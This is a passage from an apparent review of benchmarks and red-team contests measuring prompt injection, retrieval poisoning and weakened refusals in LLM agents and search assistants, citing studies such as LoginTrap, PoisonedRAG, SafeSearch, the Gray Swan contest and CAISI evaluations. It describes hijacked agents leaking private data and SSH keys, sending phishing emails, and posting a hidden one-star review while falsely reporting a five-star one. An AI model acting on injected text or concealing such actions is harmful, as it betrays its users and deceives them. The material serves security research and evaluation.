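The objection doesn't apply to phishing, where the attacker runs the whole page. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents would enter private data on a fake login path that the user's task didn't require. They copied 80 real web pages about travel, shopping, entertainment, services and information, and took 1,175 ordinary tasks for those pages from an existing dataset. Each agent received invented personal details. The attacker didn't know the user's task or which model was reading the page.

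Agents running GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in Browser Use entered the fake login path in 93 percent of tasks on average and gave up private data in 86 percent. Few agents dropped out between these steps, presumably because filling in a form is easy. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did so more often than the other two, by leaving the form unfinished, stopping early or going back to the user's task. With up to nine attempts per page, every page succeeded at least once against every model.

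Guo and colleagues then kept GPT-4o and changed the software around it. Across three agent programs, the attack success rate ranged from 68 to 89 percent and averaged 79 percent. One of the three, Skyvern, has a separate component that validates progress. Guo and colleagues suggest that the persistence this creates may help an agent finish the fake login once it has accepted the login as part of the task.

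These are among the highest rates in any fixed test, but the agent was already on the attacker's page and held the data when the attack began. The study did not measure how often an agent would land on such a page, and it had no comparison group of people, who also fall for phishing.

Rates are lower in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, which covers persuasive instructions in the interfaces of email, professional networking and similar websites. Six models followed the injection in 25 percent of tasks on average, ranging from 13 percent for GPT-5 to 43 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

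### Do different tests rank models alike?

GPT-5's attack success rate was 13 percent in that test but 96.5 percent on the imitation Amazon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results varied even more. Its attack success rate was 3.6 percent in *WASP*, 7.3 percent on AgentDojo, 42.9 percent in *RedTeamCUA*, and between 16.7 and 100 percent in *VPI-Bench*, depending on the site and software. The attacker's goals and the method of counting attempts differed between tests, so none of these figures is the model's true rate.

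Li and colleagues found almost no agreement between four benchmarks on how models rank (Kendall's W of 0.10), which suggests that different tests put models in different orders. But only two of the four, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test for prompt injection. The other two cover harmful requests from users and rule-breaking under pressure to meet targets. Ten models also scored zero on InjecAgent, so it can't rank them against each other.

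The AgentDojo figures are also puzzling. Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100 percent for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same models that followed no injection on InjecAgent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year older than Opus 4.6, has an attack success rate of 7.3 percent on AgentDojo's leaderboard. The scale may be reversed, since AgentDojo also has a security score on which 100 percent would mean that the agent resisted every attack.

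Li and colleagues say that they converted this score into a success rate, and they regard the 100 percent figures as real vulnerability. They point out that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's task areas, but that would be equally true if the scale were reversed. Reversing it would still leave at least one oddity, because AgentDojo's attacks would then succeed against Llama 4 Maverick 8 percent of the time and InjecAgent's 42 percent. It would also roughly triple the W calculated from the published scores, to about 0.45 without a correction for ties. Until someone establishes which direction is correct, the study is weak evidence that safety rankings disagree.

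### Old attacks and new models

Fixed tests are most useful when only the model changes. On the same *VPI-Bench* cases, switching Anthropic's computer-use software from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 raised the attack success rate from 4.4 to 31.7 percent on Amazon and from 12.2 to 36.7 percent on Booking.com. The rate fell slightly on email and messaging. A developer who runs such a test before a release can catch this kind of regression and see which kind of site it affects.

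The surrounding software has to stay the same as well. When Inspect Evals re-ran AgentDojo's standard attack with its own agent software, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from the leaderboard's 47.7 percent to 31.4 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose only slightly, from 7.3 to 8.5 percent. The gap between the two models shrank from 40 percentage points to 23, although neither model had changed.

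Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark for injections that take effect in a later session. A fixed set of attacks also can't show how well a model or defence withstands an attacker who observes it and changes the attack in response. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that attacks adapted to the defence succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average against defended web agents.

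## Tests of search and retrieval systems

Many tests of web agents start the agent on the hostile page or send it there. An attack through search succeeds only if the search returns the attacker's page among the few results that the software gives the model, and the text on that page then changes the model's answer or action.

### Two rates, multiplied

An attack's overall success rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the success rate once retrieved. Suppose users run 1,000 searches on a topic, the attacker's page appears in the results of 20 of them, and the attack succeeds in 12 of those 20. The retrieval rate is 2 percent, the success rate once retrieved is 60 percent, and the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2 percent. A tester who skips the search and pastes the page into the model's input would report 60 percent.

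The second rate alone can also rank systems wrongly. If another assistant's search returns the page half the time, and the assistant follows the injected instructions in only 10 percent of those cases, its overall rate is 5 percent, about four times the first assistant's.

An attack with more stages has more rates to multiply. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of false memories planted in agents, multiplies the rates at which an agent stores the memory, later retrieves it, and then uses it. If each step worked 80 percent of the time, the whole attack would work about 51 percent of the time. Each rate has to be measured only on cases that passed the previous step. Multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by a success rate from another is therefore a guess, because the texts that a search returns may not be the ones that succeed against a model.

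Most published tests measure only the last stage, after the malicious text has been retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the ways testers guarantee retrieval. In one, the user asks the assistant to deal with the latest email, which is the attacker's. In another, the document collection consists of a single malicious text.

### PoisonedRAG

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks up passages in a database and has a model answer from them. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how easily an outsider could make such a system give a chosen wrong answer. They used three public collections of Wikipedia or web passages, each containing 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and picked 100 factual questions for each collection. For every question, they had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer and added five short passages supporting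 it to the database. The system then retrieved the five passages that best matched the question, and the model answered from those. An attack succeeded if the wrong answer appeared in the response.

In the main version, the attacker could not read the database or query either the retriever or the model. The attack succeeded for 88 to 99 percent of questions, depending on the collection and the model. The eight models tested included GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. When people checked some of the responses by hand, the rates were mostly a little lower, falling from 97 to 92 percent for GPT-4 on one collection.

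The five planted passages were a tiny share of a collection of millions, but the model received only the five passages the retriever selected. On that same collection, the retriever picked 96 percent of the planted texts, so on average 4.8 of the five were false. A model that repeats a claim found in nearly all its sources is working roughly as its developer intended. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

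The test also assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance and that the question had one short factual answer. Passages entered the database without any check on who had written them. These assumptions are reasonable for an open wiki or a company's document store with careless permissions, but less so for a search engine, where five new pages from an unknown site would have to displace established ones.

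### Falsehoods and instructions

The passages in PoisonedRAG contain false statements that the model treats as true. This isn't prompt injection by the usual definition, since the model is still doing what its user asked. Training a model not to follow instructions in web pages doesn't help, because the passages contain no instructions.

Zou and colleagues also planted instructions that told the model which answer to give. The table compares these with false passages that had nothing added to help retrieval. PaLM 2 generated the answers, and all figures are percentages.

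| Collection | Planted text | Planted passages retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Falsehoods | 48 | 69 |
| Natural Questions | Instructions | 73 | 62 |
| HotpotQA | Falsehoods | 99 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | Instructions | 99 | 93 |
| MS-MARCO | Falsehoods | 36 | 57 |
| MS-MARCO | Instructions | 75 | 71 |

On Natural Questions, the retriever returned far fewer false statements than instructions, yet the false statements succeeded more often. They also succeeded more often on HotpotQA, where the retriever returned both equally. Instructions succeeded more often only on MS-MARCO, where the retriever returned twice as many of them as false statements. Once retrieved, a false statement seems to be at least as effective as an instruction, although the test used only one form of instruction and the models date from 2023 or earlier.

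Planted text rarely produced the wrong answer just by being retrieved. Text that matched the question but contained no false answer took all five places in the results, yet the wrong answer appeared only 2 to 6 percent of the time.

### Measuring both stages for injected instructions

Chang and colleagues tested whether search systems retrieve malicious instructions when users ask natural questions. They used 11 standard test collections, covering subjects including news, finance and scientific abstracts. Ordinary malicious text never appeared in the top five results, regardless of the size of the collection or the length of the question. If the system never retrieves the malicious text, the attack fails, even if the model would have followed the instructions in it.

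The researchers then tuned the planted text to match a particular question, without access to the retriever's internals. This raised its retrieval rate to nearly 100 percent on all 11 collections and with eight different embedding models, which score how close two texts are in meaning. Finally, they tested the whole attack by having a user ask a group of cooperating agents running GPT-4o to summarise emails on a common topic, in a mailbox that already contained many relevant messages. In about 80 percent of trials, one planted email led the agents to run code that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers.

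The result shows that a single hostile document won't necessarily get lost among thousands of good ones. But each planted text was tuned to one question, so a real attacker would have to guess what users will ask. The result also applies better to a mailbox than to the web. Anyone can send a message to a mailbox, and the retriever in this study ranked messages only by how well their text matched the query. A web search engine also considers a site's reputation and tries to remove spam, which the study's retrieval rates don't account for.

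In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 of the selected injected instructions reached the top five search results. The paper tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, each with two versions of the developer's instructions, which gave 416 responses to the attacked searches. No attack was confirmed as successful, and 16 responses were too ambiguous to judge. A filter on the search results kept 83 of the 104 injected instructions (80 percent) from reaching the models, but there were no confirmed successful attacks for it to prevent.

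The models may have been too weak to carry out the injected instructions. They answered only 38 to 52 percent of ordinary questions correctly, and five responses first counted as successful attacks did not contain the encoded text the attacker had asked for. As with the clumsy web agents in *WASP*, a stronger model might detect the attack or carry it out properly.

### Manipulated recommendations

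Shops and manufacturers have an incentive to influence what a search assistant recommends. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested such manipulation on two public search assistants, Bing and Perplexity. When a user asked Bing to recommend a camera, manipulated text made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend the targeted camera. Both explicit instructions and false claims without any instruction worked.

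They also found that one seller gains by manipulating the assistant, but when several do it at once, all of them appear less often than if none had tried. They described this as a prisoner's dilemma, since each seller is better off attacking no matter what the others do. They expected such attacks to appear on real websites, and surveys of the public web have since found attempts to manipulate reputations. Both products have changed a great deal since 2024, so the camera figure does not measure how they behave now.

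*SIREN* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) captured live web pages, edited one and measured whether a chosen product or company moved to first place in the model's ranking. The other sources stayed the same, so the test isolates the second stage. Across 23 kinds of edit, plain claims about rankings generally worked better than instructions to the model, though the size of the difference depended on the model. This agrees with the PoisonedRAG figures and suggests that defences which look only for instructions will miss much of the manipulation.

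### One unreliable website among real results

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of search agents. It has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: prompt injection, harmful output, hidden advertising, bias and misinformation. In each case, a user asks an innocent question and the agent fetches five real Google results with the text of each page. The testers add one unreliable website, written by a language model, to the end of the list. A second language model judges whether the answer shows the intended harm, and people agreed with its judgements more than 95 percent of the time.

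In the simplest set-up, the software searches for the user's exact words and the model answers from the results. Attacks through the unreliable site succeeded in an average of 63 percent of runs across 17 models. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest rate, at 90.5 percent. Its rate fell when it could choose what to search for, and again in a "deep research" set-up that splits the question into parts and searches repeatedly. The table shows its attack success rates as percentages.

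| Set-up for GPT-4.1-mini | Prompt injection | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed search | 88.9 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Model chooses its searches | 79.4 | 90.6 | 77.8 |
| Deep research | 9.4 | 77.2 | 57.4 |

Deep research nearly eliminated successful prompt injection but left most of the failures caused by misinformation. Other models showed a similar pattern. When GPT-5 chose its own searches, it followed no injected instructions, but other kinds of unreliable content still misled it. A model can learn to ignore instructions in web pages, but to reject a false claim about a recent event, it has to check whether the claim is true.

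Deep research did better largely because it searched more. When Dong and colleagues made both of the more flexible set-ups run nine searches, the simpler one had the lower rate, 37 percent compared with 46 percent. However, the test design favours extra searches, because the unreliable site appears only in the first search and later ones return only genuine results. Later searches could also return false results if an attacker had several sites or if many sites had copied a false story.

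The 63 percent success rate applies only once the added site has been retrieved. Dong and colleagues note that it doesn't estimate how often search assistants mislead people. They kept only cases that had fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a trial run, which pushes the rates up. On the other hand, they added only one site, put it last, and didn't ask for it to be persuasive. They left out commercial search assistants because the test requires control of the search tool, so the results don't reflect any ranking or filtering those products add.

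Their evidence on the first stage is only indicative. In a sample of 8,933 highly ranked results for typical questions, 380 (4.3 percent) came from content farms or similar sites of low credibility. If such results were spread at random, about one search in five would include at least one in its top five results. Most content farms want advertising income and have no interest in hijacking an AI, so these figures measure how common poor sources are, not how common attacks are. In a separate check on 1,000 health questions, turning search on changed the model's yes-or-no answer 46 times, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

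### Does retrieved text weaken refusals?

Ordinary web text, with no attack in it, makes many models refuse harmful requests less often. The increase in harmful answers ranges from almost nothing to nearly 40 percentage points and is largest in small open-weight models.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged whether the answers were safe. To see whether the paragraphs themselves caused the unsafe answers, the researchers also had two models check each set of paragraphs for harmful material, and 94.7 percent of the sets contained none. The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe for six of the models.

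| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Safe documents accompanied 82 percent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers because they were much more common than unsafe ones. In some of these answers, the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. Gemma's low rate is misleading because it was poor at using documents at all, and refused 22 percent of harmless questions when it had them.

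Retrieval also got in the way of some attacks. Jailbreak prompts that worked on a model without documents failed once documents surrounded them.

The comparison changes two things at once, since the model receives both documents and an instruction to answer from them. An and colleagues suspect the instruction matters, because summarising sources looks unlike the situations where models learned to refuse. The last two columns also cover different questions. Unsafe documents turned up mostly for questions about malware, so the subject may explain some of the gap between those columns.

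*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested whether retrieved documents weaken refusals through their content or just by making the input longer. Five open-weight models received the same 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random articles on subjects such as birds. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the article contained the answer. Random articles made every model safer than it was with no documents, partly because the models said they couldn't find the information. Longer input alone therefore didn't weaken refusals.

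Indira Saravanan and Fraser's articles on the right topic but without the answer are the closest match to An and colleagues' safe documents, but the two studies' results partly disagree. With these articles, three of the five models gave harmful answers no more often than usual, Phi-4 did so slightly more often, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful. In one case, Qwen said that the documents didn't contain what the user wanted, then listed steps from its own knowledge. The results may differ because a paragraph can pass as safe and still contain part of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked that their articles did not.

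*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models refused harmful requests when they could search Wikipedia or the live web. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini refused 96 percent of one set of requests and 75 percent of another. With Wikipedia, it refused 85 and 68 percent. With the live web, it refused 85 to 89 percent of the first set and 57 to 63 percent of the second, depending on the agent software. The live web reduced refusals more than Wikipedia did only on the second set, and the margins of error overlap. In a further test with a small Llama model, retrieving one document caused most of the decline, and retrieving more added little.

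The rate of harmful answers also depends on whether the model can choose to search. Another paper titled *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested models in three setups on 313 harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14 percent of requests without search, 51 percent when the software always added documents, and 27 percent when the model decided whether to search. The 14-billion-parameter version's rate rose from 9 to 17 percent when documents were always added, but was 8 percent when it could choose. After further training to answer factual questions, the 7B agent searched more and its harmful rate rose to 36 percent. Removing unsafe documents from its search results lowered the rate only to 35 percent, which again suggests that hostile or harmful pages aren't the main cause.

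There is little evidence on current models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6 percent of harmful requests without tools and 18.1 percent with them, but the requests combined images with text and the tools were not specifically for search. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) found that search overturned between 20 and 67 percent of correct refusals, but these were refusals to answer questions that have no answer. This suggests that models generally tend to keep going once a search has begun, which may or may not extend to dangerous requests. Retrieval can also make systems refuse harmless questions, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that these refusals depend in part on whether the retrieved documents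 contain harmful text.

These studies mostly tested models without the filters that commercial products usually add on the question, the retrieved text and the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

None of these comparisons measured how often a model answered the same forbidden question with and without a jailbreak planted in a web page. Greshake and colleagues' early success with Bing Chat shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it works. The "harmful output" cases in Dong and colleagues' test come closest. In those cases, the user asked an innocent question and the unreliable site supplied the harmful content, which reached the answer in 59 percent of runs with a single fixed search.

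## Contests and government tests with attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker looks at a failed attempt, changes the text and tries again. Real attackers can do this, but fixed tests don't simulate it. In tests that do, the attacker is either a person, often competing for prize money, or a program that rewrites its attacks based on the target's responses.

Suppose a fixed list contains 100 attacks and two of them work on a new model, an attack success rate of 2 percent. An adaptive attacker uses the next 100 attempts to try variants of those two. If 30 of the variants work, the success rate for those attempts is 30 percent, although the model hasn't changed. The developer might then train the model to resist every attack on the list, which lowers that list's success rate to zero, but the attacker can still try ideas that were never on it.

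The success rate in an adaptive test depends heavily on which attempts the tester counts. Most of an attacker's early attempts fail, so a rate based on every attempt stays low even when the attacker ends up with a text that nearly always works. A rate based only on the finished attack, tried on new tasks, can be very high. The largest recent contest counted every attempt, while US government testers reported the success of finished attacks, so the wide gap between their percentages has little to do with the models.

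### From 11 to 81 percent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until 2025, runs the US government's tests. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. At the time, this model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded against it 11 percent of the time.

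CAISI staff and red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

The attacks worked on the held-back tasks, so they didn't succeed only because they suited the tasks the team had practised on. They also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking settings, which the team hadn't used to develop them. This makes them more dangerous than attacks that work only when the user makes a particular request.

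The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better than its predecessor at resisting the attacks already in AgentDojo, but it was not hard to hijack.

CAISI also looked separately at five attacker goals, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but the rate was high for running a malicious program and low for the mass theft of files. The average gives each goal equal weight, regardless of how serious it is.

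The average success rate rose to 80 percent with 25 attempts at each goal. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been close to 100 percent, so successes were clustered, as in Anthropic's browser tests.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so the 81 percent figure does not show how vulnerable current models are. But newer tests have found similar gaps in success rate between known attacks and attacks designed for the target.

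### The Gray Swan contest

Gray Swan has since run a much larger test with human attackers, and published the results in March 2026. The aim was to see whether an attacker could hijack an agent without its user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded.

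The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker's text is among the existing reviews that the assistant reads. The attacker wants the assistant to post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted the five-star one. Participants picked a scenario and an unnamed model. They saw the whole conversation, including the developer's instructions, but wrote only the injected text.

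An attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the exact harmful action, for example by calling the right tool with the right details or opening a particular web address. A language model read the agent's final response, without seeing the injected text, and scored it against one to three criteria for that scenario. Typically the response had to give no hint that anything was wrong, and in some scenarios it also had to offer a false explanation. This second check ignored the agent's reasoning, which users often don't see.

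The reported rates count only harmful actions that the agent also concealed, so they are lower than the rates at which agents did something harmful. Concealment matters because a user whose agent discloses what it did has at least some chance of undoing the damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest reported rate of the 13 models, 8.5 percent. It took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those also passed the second judge. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest reported rate, 0.5 percent. Only 23.7 percent of its harmful actions passed the second judge, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts. Gemini's reported rate is therefore 17 times Claude's, but its rate of harmful action is only about eight times as high.

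The rates cover 37 scenarios, leaving out four from a pilot round. They count every conversation a participant started, including those never submitted for judging. At a rate of 0.5 percent, participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 looks less secure when measured by scenario, since participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 (35 percent), compared with all 37 for Gemini. Opus 4.5 also did worse against stronger attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with a single attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100.

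Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82 percent of attempts on tool use, 3.13 percent on computer use and 2.51 percent on coding. The organisers suspect that coding agents did best because their scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training data. If so, the other two settings might look worse than they should. However, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often on computer use (16.2 percent) than on tool use (8.9 percent), as did attacks on Opus 4.5 (1.1 and 0.6 percent). This matters for browsing because a browser agent that works from screenshots has much the same job as a computer-use agent, although the contest had only eight computer-use scenarios.

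Successful attacks on most models accumulated at a fairly steady pace, but those on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and one other model came faster between roughly the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts. The organisers think participants may have found an effective approach by then and reused it.

Effort was uneven, with the 50 most active people accounting for about 88 percent of the activity and GPT-5.1 included only in the second round. A participant who sends hundreds of poor attacks to one model lowers its measured attack success rate without making it safer. However, models with higher rates did not attract more participants, and the order of the models stayed much the same throughout, so the large differences in rate probably reflect the models rather than the uneven effort.

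Letting attackers see the whole conversation raises the measured success rates, but requiring concealment and counting practice attempts both lower them. The organisers are therefore only partly right to call their rates an upper bound on what a single injection can achieve, on the grounds that real attackers rarely see the whole conversation.

Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design and published analysis, and its models performed best. OpenAI and Meta also gave advice or comments. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they are unlikely to have favoured any developer, and CAISI contributed to the methods of analysis. The scenarios could still have suited some developers' training better than others'.

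Gray Swan had held a bigger contest with the UK AI Security Institute a year earlier. In a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). That is a success rate of 3.4 percent, but The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives an average of 12.7 percent, presumably because attempts were counted or weighted differently. Comparing the 3.4 percent with the later contest's 3.2 percent reveals little, because the models, scenarios and rules had all changed.

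### Transfer between models

After the 2026 contest, the organisers measured transfer, meaning how often an attack made for one model works on another. They selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. For models that can't read images, they used 2,449 of these attacks. The table gives the results for seven models.

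| Model | Weights | Selected attacks that succeeded (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 30 |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45 |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53 |

These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every attack on the list had already worked on at least one model. The list also draws far more on successful attacks against weak models than against strong ones, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5. When testing a model, the organisers didn't remove the attacks that had been collected from it. At least half of the 44 worked on Opus 4.5 again, so they make up a third or more of the about 67 attacks that succeeded against it.

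Attacks that had succeeded against a robust model transferred far more widely. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of trials against each of the other models. Attacks made for Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded in 25 to 64 percent of trials against more vulnerable models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 fell in between, succeeding in 1 to 5 percent of trials against Opus 4.5 and more than 10 percent against every other model.

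The organisers think that an attack able to overcome strong safety training must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which most models share. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also gives shared weaknesses as a possible cause. But some of the effect may come from the scenarios. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 come from a minority of scenarios, which may be easier to attack on every model. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacks that worked on strong models with attacks that worked on weak models in the same scenarios.

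Attackers who practise on a free open-weight model learn little about how to hijack Opus 4.5, but an attack that beats Opus 4.5 will probably work on many other models too. Such an attack is especially useful on a web page, where the attacker can't choose which model reads it. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

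Attacks also often transferred between models in the earlier contest. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's results, Andy Zou says 15 to 50 percent of attacks worked on other models.

Gray Swan has published only 95 of the attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. It gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models and shared the full set with the two government institutes. A developer can train a model on the attacks it received, so a better score on the benchmark built from contest attacks may show only that the model has learned to recognise those attacks.

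### Capability and robustness

More capable models might resist injection better because they understand what is going on, but they might also be more dangerous once hijacked, as the clumsy web agents in *WASP* suggested. The contest organisers compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant (p = 0.3) and accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation between models.

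With only 13 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the contest can't rule out a moderate link between capability and attack success. It does show that a particular model's capability is a poor guide to how often attacks on it succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 percent on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2.

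Within a family, the more capable model tended to be safer. The attack success rates for the three Claude models were 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent for Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. Opus, the most capable Claude model, concealed its harmful actions less often than Haiku did, with 23.7 percent passing the second judge compared with 41.9 percent of Haiku's. The organisers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. These results fit that conclusion, but three Claude models and two Nova models are a small sample to generalise from.

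### Automated attackers and open-weight models

Human contests are slow and expensive to repeat, so researchers also use programs as adaptive attackers. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such a program with the fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The paper tested four open-weight models from Chinese developers on 510 AgentDojo cases and 248 InjecAgent cases. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

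| Model | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, adaptive | InjecAgent, fixed | InjecAgent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 33.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 2.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3 | 32.4 | 3.6 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 90.3 |

InjecAgent's fixed attacks almost never succeeded, as in Li and colleagues' test, but the adaptive program succeeded between a third and nine tenths of the time on the same cases. An older adaptive program that Chen and colleagues ran for comparison gave similar results, including a 91.5 percent success rate against DeepSeek on InjecAgent, so the increase doesn't depend on the design of one attack program.

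Part of the increase comes from extra attempts, because the program could revise an attack several times and needed to succeed only once per case. Against GLM-5.1, the program raised the success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 24.6 to 42.3 percent, but left the rates on office and travel tasks at 2.1 and 1.3 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that results differ because the attacker's goals in banking and Slack look more like things a user might ask for.

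Both tests ranked the four models in the same order under adaptive attack, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Fixed tests of the same models ranked Qwen and DeepSeek in opposite orders, though on InjecAgent the difference was a single case. Four models are too few to show whether adaptive tests generally rank models more consistently than fixed tests do.

### US tests of Chinese models

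In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

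The announcement gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. Rates of 12 and 1 percent would produce the same ratio as rates of 60 and 5 percent, but the risk to a user would be very different. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in one set of tests, DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts and the leading US model sent none, which suggests high rates for at least one goal.

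The announcement also promotes American AI, and in it the Secretary of Commerce warns against relying on foreign models, so evidence from other sources is useful. Gray Swan's contest offers some support for the same pattern. Participants hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, and the Claude and GPT models had notably lower attack success rates than the other families. But the 12-to-1 ratio can't show what difference open weights make, because it compares DeepSeek with a group of American models that includes gpt-oss, which also has open weights. NIST gives no separate hijacking figure for gpt-oss.

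The following summer, CAISI tested a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The testers placed attacks with four attacker goals in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated workplace. They began with 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, goal and type of document, they picked the attack that was most effective on one set of cases and measured it on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

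They then let an automated attacker search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out for more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed American ones. A developer who ran only the public attacks would have seen a perfect score. This second comparison used one attacker goal, one type of document and five runs per model, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

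### Open-weight and closed models

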